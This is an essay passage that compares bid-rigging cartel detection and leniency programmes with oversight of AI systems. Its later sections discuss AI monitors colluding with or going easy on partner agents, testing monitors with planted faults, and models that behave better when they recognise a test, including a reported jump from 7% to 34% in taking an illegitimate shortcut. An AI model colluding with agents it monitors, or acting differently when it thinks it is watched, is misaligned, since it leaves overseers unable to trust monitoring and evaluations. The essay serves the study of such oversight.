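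Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, applied screens to 13 markets in seven countries. Their program links tenders held at about the same time with nearly the same bidders. If firms A, B, C and D bid for one contract and A, B, C and E for another, the two tenders share three of five bidders, so their similarity is 0.6. A suspicious pattern in one tender makes the program more likely to flag the tenders linked to it, so one normal-looking tender isn't enough to clear a cartel.

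The program learned from some markets and then classified tenders in others. It was right 91% of the time on average across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, Japan, and 84% across a wider set of 12. It did poorly on the US milk market, where bid rigging had hardly changed the pattern of bids. Screens also tend to work less well when only some of the bidders collude, because the honest bids make the pattern harder to see, according to *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020). Earlier methods classified 84% of cases correctly when every bidder was in the cartel, but only 61% to 77% when some were not.

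### A cartel that looked competitive

From January 1999 to March 2005, road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged virtually every contract. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) uses the cartel's own written rules to describe how it worked. Members met every week and assigned each contract, mainly based on who had the least work on hand and who was closest to the site. The other members then prepared higher bids, with enough paperwork to justify them. Anyone who disobeyed risked losing access to asphalt, which the members largely controlled.

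A firm with idle machines near the site has low costs, so it would often have won without collusion too. The rigged bids therefore followed costs much as competitive bids do, and standard statistical tests often failed to detect the collusion. But the cartel raised prices by about 45% or more. If prices rose by 45% on all 183 rigged tenders in the data, which were worth 248 million Swiss francs, the buyers overpaid by about 77 million.

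The engineers who estimated the cost of each contract didn't expose the cartel either, because they had come to treat its prices as normal. The lowest bids were close to their estimates or above them while the cartel lasted, and about 30 percentage points below them after it collapsed.

### How many alarms are real?

A screen can also accuse innocent firms, and its accuracy is a poor measure of how often it does. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the number of cases, so the figure depends on the mix of cases. The Ticino data contain 183 rigged tenders and 40 competitive ones, so a program that called every tender rigged would be 82% accurate even though it was wrong about all 40 competitive ones.

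Collusion is presumably much rarer in most of the markets that an authority might screen. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 is collusive, and that a screen catches 90% of the collusive episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. Among 100,000 episodes, 100 are collusive and the screen catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

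The false alarm rate may be higher than 1%. Imhof, Viklund and Huber also ran their program on tenders in California, where no court had found collusion, and it classified 94% to 99% of them as competitive. If the market was competitive, the other 1% to 6% were false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 6%, fewer than 2% of the alarms in the example would be real.

A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real cases but only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. But two screens that use the same bids probably make some of the same mistakes. An authority can also concentrate on markets where it already suspects a cartel. If 1 in 10 episodes there were collusive, 91% of the original screen's alarms would be real. More commonly, most alarms are false, as with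 the language model that screened earnings calls. Harrington rejected almost two-thirds of the high-scoring transcripts he reviewed.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but authorities usually need more evidence before they can punish anyone. According to Chassang and Ortner, unusual prices rarely satisfy an American court unless a whistleblower or a member of the conspiracy comes forward. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs have needed plausible evidence of an agreement even to see the defendants' documents. Chassang and Ortner think good screens could help plaintiffs meet this requirement.

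### Testing a monitor with known faults

An AI operator has an advantage over a competition authority, because it can create cases to which it knows the answer. Suppose an operator plants 200 faults in code written by the agent that a monitor usually watches, and 200 similar faults in code by an unrelated agent. The monitor catches 120 of the faults in its partner's work and 180 of those in the stranger's. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It has caught 60% in one case and 90% in the other, a gap of 30 percentage points. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

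√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 22 and 38 points, and luck is not a plausible explanation.

Detecting a smaller gap takes more faults. If the monitor had caught 85% of its partner's faults instead of 60%, the gap would be 5 points with a standard error of more than 3 points, so the operator couldn't rule out chance. With 1,000 faults in each set, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points.

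The comparison with a stranger matters because a monitor that had always been lenient to its partner would show no change over time. An operator who looked only at the monitor's past record could make the same mistake as the engineers in Ticino.

The partner's code may simply be harder to review. To check this, the operator can give both sets of code to a second monitor. If that monitor catches 170 faults in the partner's code and 180 in the stranger's, the difference in difficulty explains about 5 points of the gap. The other 25 points, with a standard error of about 5, seem to come from the pairing.

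This still doesn't show that the monitor and the agent are colluding, because they may only share a blind spot. For example, the monitor may read code less critically when the code matches what it would have written. A court would have to know which explanation was right before punishing anyone, but the operator has reason to change the pairing either way, since the monitor is missing 40% of the faults it is there to catch.

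Being able to change pairings easily also makes false alarms less serious. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) uses similar tests to look for scientific reviewers who favour one another's papers. These permutation tests reshuffle the data many times to see how often chance produces an equally suspicious pattern. On data from the machine learning conference ICLR, they wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of groups when the reviewers were honest. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 honest pairs might get up to ten false alarms, but it could test those pairs again or give them new partners, which would do much less harm than a conference accusing ten innocent groups of researchers.

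The main limit of testing monitors with planted faults is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An operator can also take real faults that users or staff discover later and check which monitors let them through. This evidence arrives slowly and excludes faults that nobody finds.

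### Rewarding the first to confess

Screens can only provide signs of collusion, but a cartel's members know about it first-hand, so competition authorities use leniency programmes that give the biggest cut in punishment to the first member to come forward. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating their prices. MAN had revealed the cartel and paid nothing, avoiding a fine of about €1.2 billion, according to Idowu and colleagues. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got smaller reductions that depended on how early and how fully they cooperated.

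Leniency can also deter firms from colluding by giving each a reason to distrust the others. Suppose two firms would each gain 20 from another year of collusion and would each pay a fine of 100 if convicted. *Swimming in Dark Water* cites studies that put the chance of detection and conviction at 10% to 20% a year, so this example uses 15%. If both stay silent, each can expect 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 5. A firm that confesses alone gives up the gain but pays no fine, so it gets 0. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and can expect to lose 50. A firm that stays silent while the other confesses loses 100.

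Let q be the probability that the other firm will confess. On average,

staying silent brings 5(1 − q) − 100q = 5 − 105q, and confessing brings −50q.

Confessing is better if q is more than 1/11, or about 9%. Both firms would prefer to keep quiet, but a fairly small doubt about the other is enough to make each confess. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would pay the full fine, so doubting the other firm would give it no reason to confess.

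Bourveau and colleagues found that prices and profit margins fell among American companies exposed to foreign leniency laws. This is the best evidence that leniency works in practice, because it suggests that the laws weakened collusion as well as producing confessions. Authorities can also reward individuals. Idowu and colleagues cite research suggesting that American schemes that pay informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of useful tips.

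An AI model owns no property and can't go to prison, but a developer can reward or penalise its behaviour during training by raising or lowering its score, which makes that behaviour more or less likely. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs for two competing platforms learned to collude. Chica's team then lowered a program's score whenever it charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and almost disappeared when the penalty was large. The penalty depended only on prices, so the researchers didn't need to find a message.

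Those programs did nothing except try to raise their scores. A deployed language model may no longer be learning, in which case a reward can't change its habits. It might still respond to the promise of a reward, since it learned from text written by people who would respond to one, but an operator has little reason to rely on that.

Idowu and colleagues propose a closer analogue of leniency, in which the first agent to abandon a collusive scheme and hand over the relevant records avoids any penalty, and later reports bring less leniency. This should work best between agents that have different aims and can't predict each other. Two copies of one model may share aims and be able to predict each other. If each expects the other to stay silent because it would do so itself, q is close to zero and neither hurries to confess. But if training makes one copy inclined to report misconduct, the other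 probably will be too. For copies, then, training a habit of reporting looks more promising than relying on the threat that a partner will report first.

A reward for reports could also produce false ones. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a correct accusation and loses c points for a wrong one. If it thinks the accusation has a probability p of being right, it expects to gain from reporting when

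p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1 the model should report anything it thinks more likely than not, and with c = 9 it should wait until it is 90% sure. To set c, a developer must decide how many false reports it will accept to catch one real case. The developer also has to know which reports were right. In training, the developer can stage the misconduct, but if it rewards reports about real work that it can't check, it may teach the model to make accusations that merely sound convincing.

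### Looking inside the model

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that kept emissions low in tests but not in normal driving. Chassang and Ortner mention the scandal as a warning that complex software, such as pricing programs, is hard to audit. A laboratory that measures only the exhaust during a standard test can't detect this, but an engineer who understands the software might.

As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't understand by reading them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into text. One half of the tool writes a description of an activation, and the other half tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both halves for an accurate reconstruction,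 so the description has to carry information about what the model was computing.

Such a tool could help determine whether a monitor that passes code containing a planted fault has a blind spot or detected the fault and passed the code anyway. The planted fault alone can't show which. If the tool's description of the monitor's activations mentions the fault, the monitor seems to have detected it. If the description doesn't mention the fault, a blind spot becomes more likely, though the tool may have missed something.

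The tool has weaknesses. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. Both halves also start out as copies of the model under examination, so an operator who distrusts the model would be relying on a tool derived from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods, and an operator would have to do the same. The operator also needs access to the activations, which it may not get if it rents its monitor from another developer. Choosing a monitor of different origin could therefore make the monitor harder to inspect.

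Interest in such tools is growing because models' written output may become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let one system monitor another are weakening, some faster than expected. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a similar reason for the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally: more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in what it writes. Lindsey reports that tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary defence.

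These tools can also reveal whether a model thinks it is being tested. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model believed this but didn't say so. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge score each audit transcript from 1 to 10, using evidence from inside the model. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of the transcripts, meaning the evidence linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

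One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of attempts. When the instructions opened with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

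If a monitor were similarly careful whenever it recognised a test, it might catch nearly all the planted faults in both its partner's work and the stranger's, and the difference between the two detection rates would shrink. An operator with access to the monitor's activations could exclude the cases where it seemed to recognise the test. But if that were 43% of cases, the operator would lose nearly half its data, and the remaining faults might not be typical of real work.
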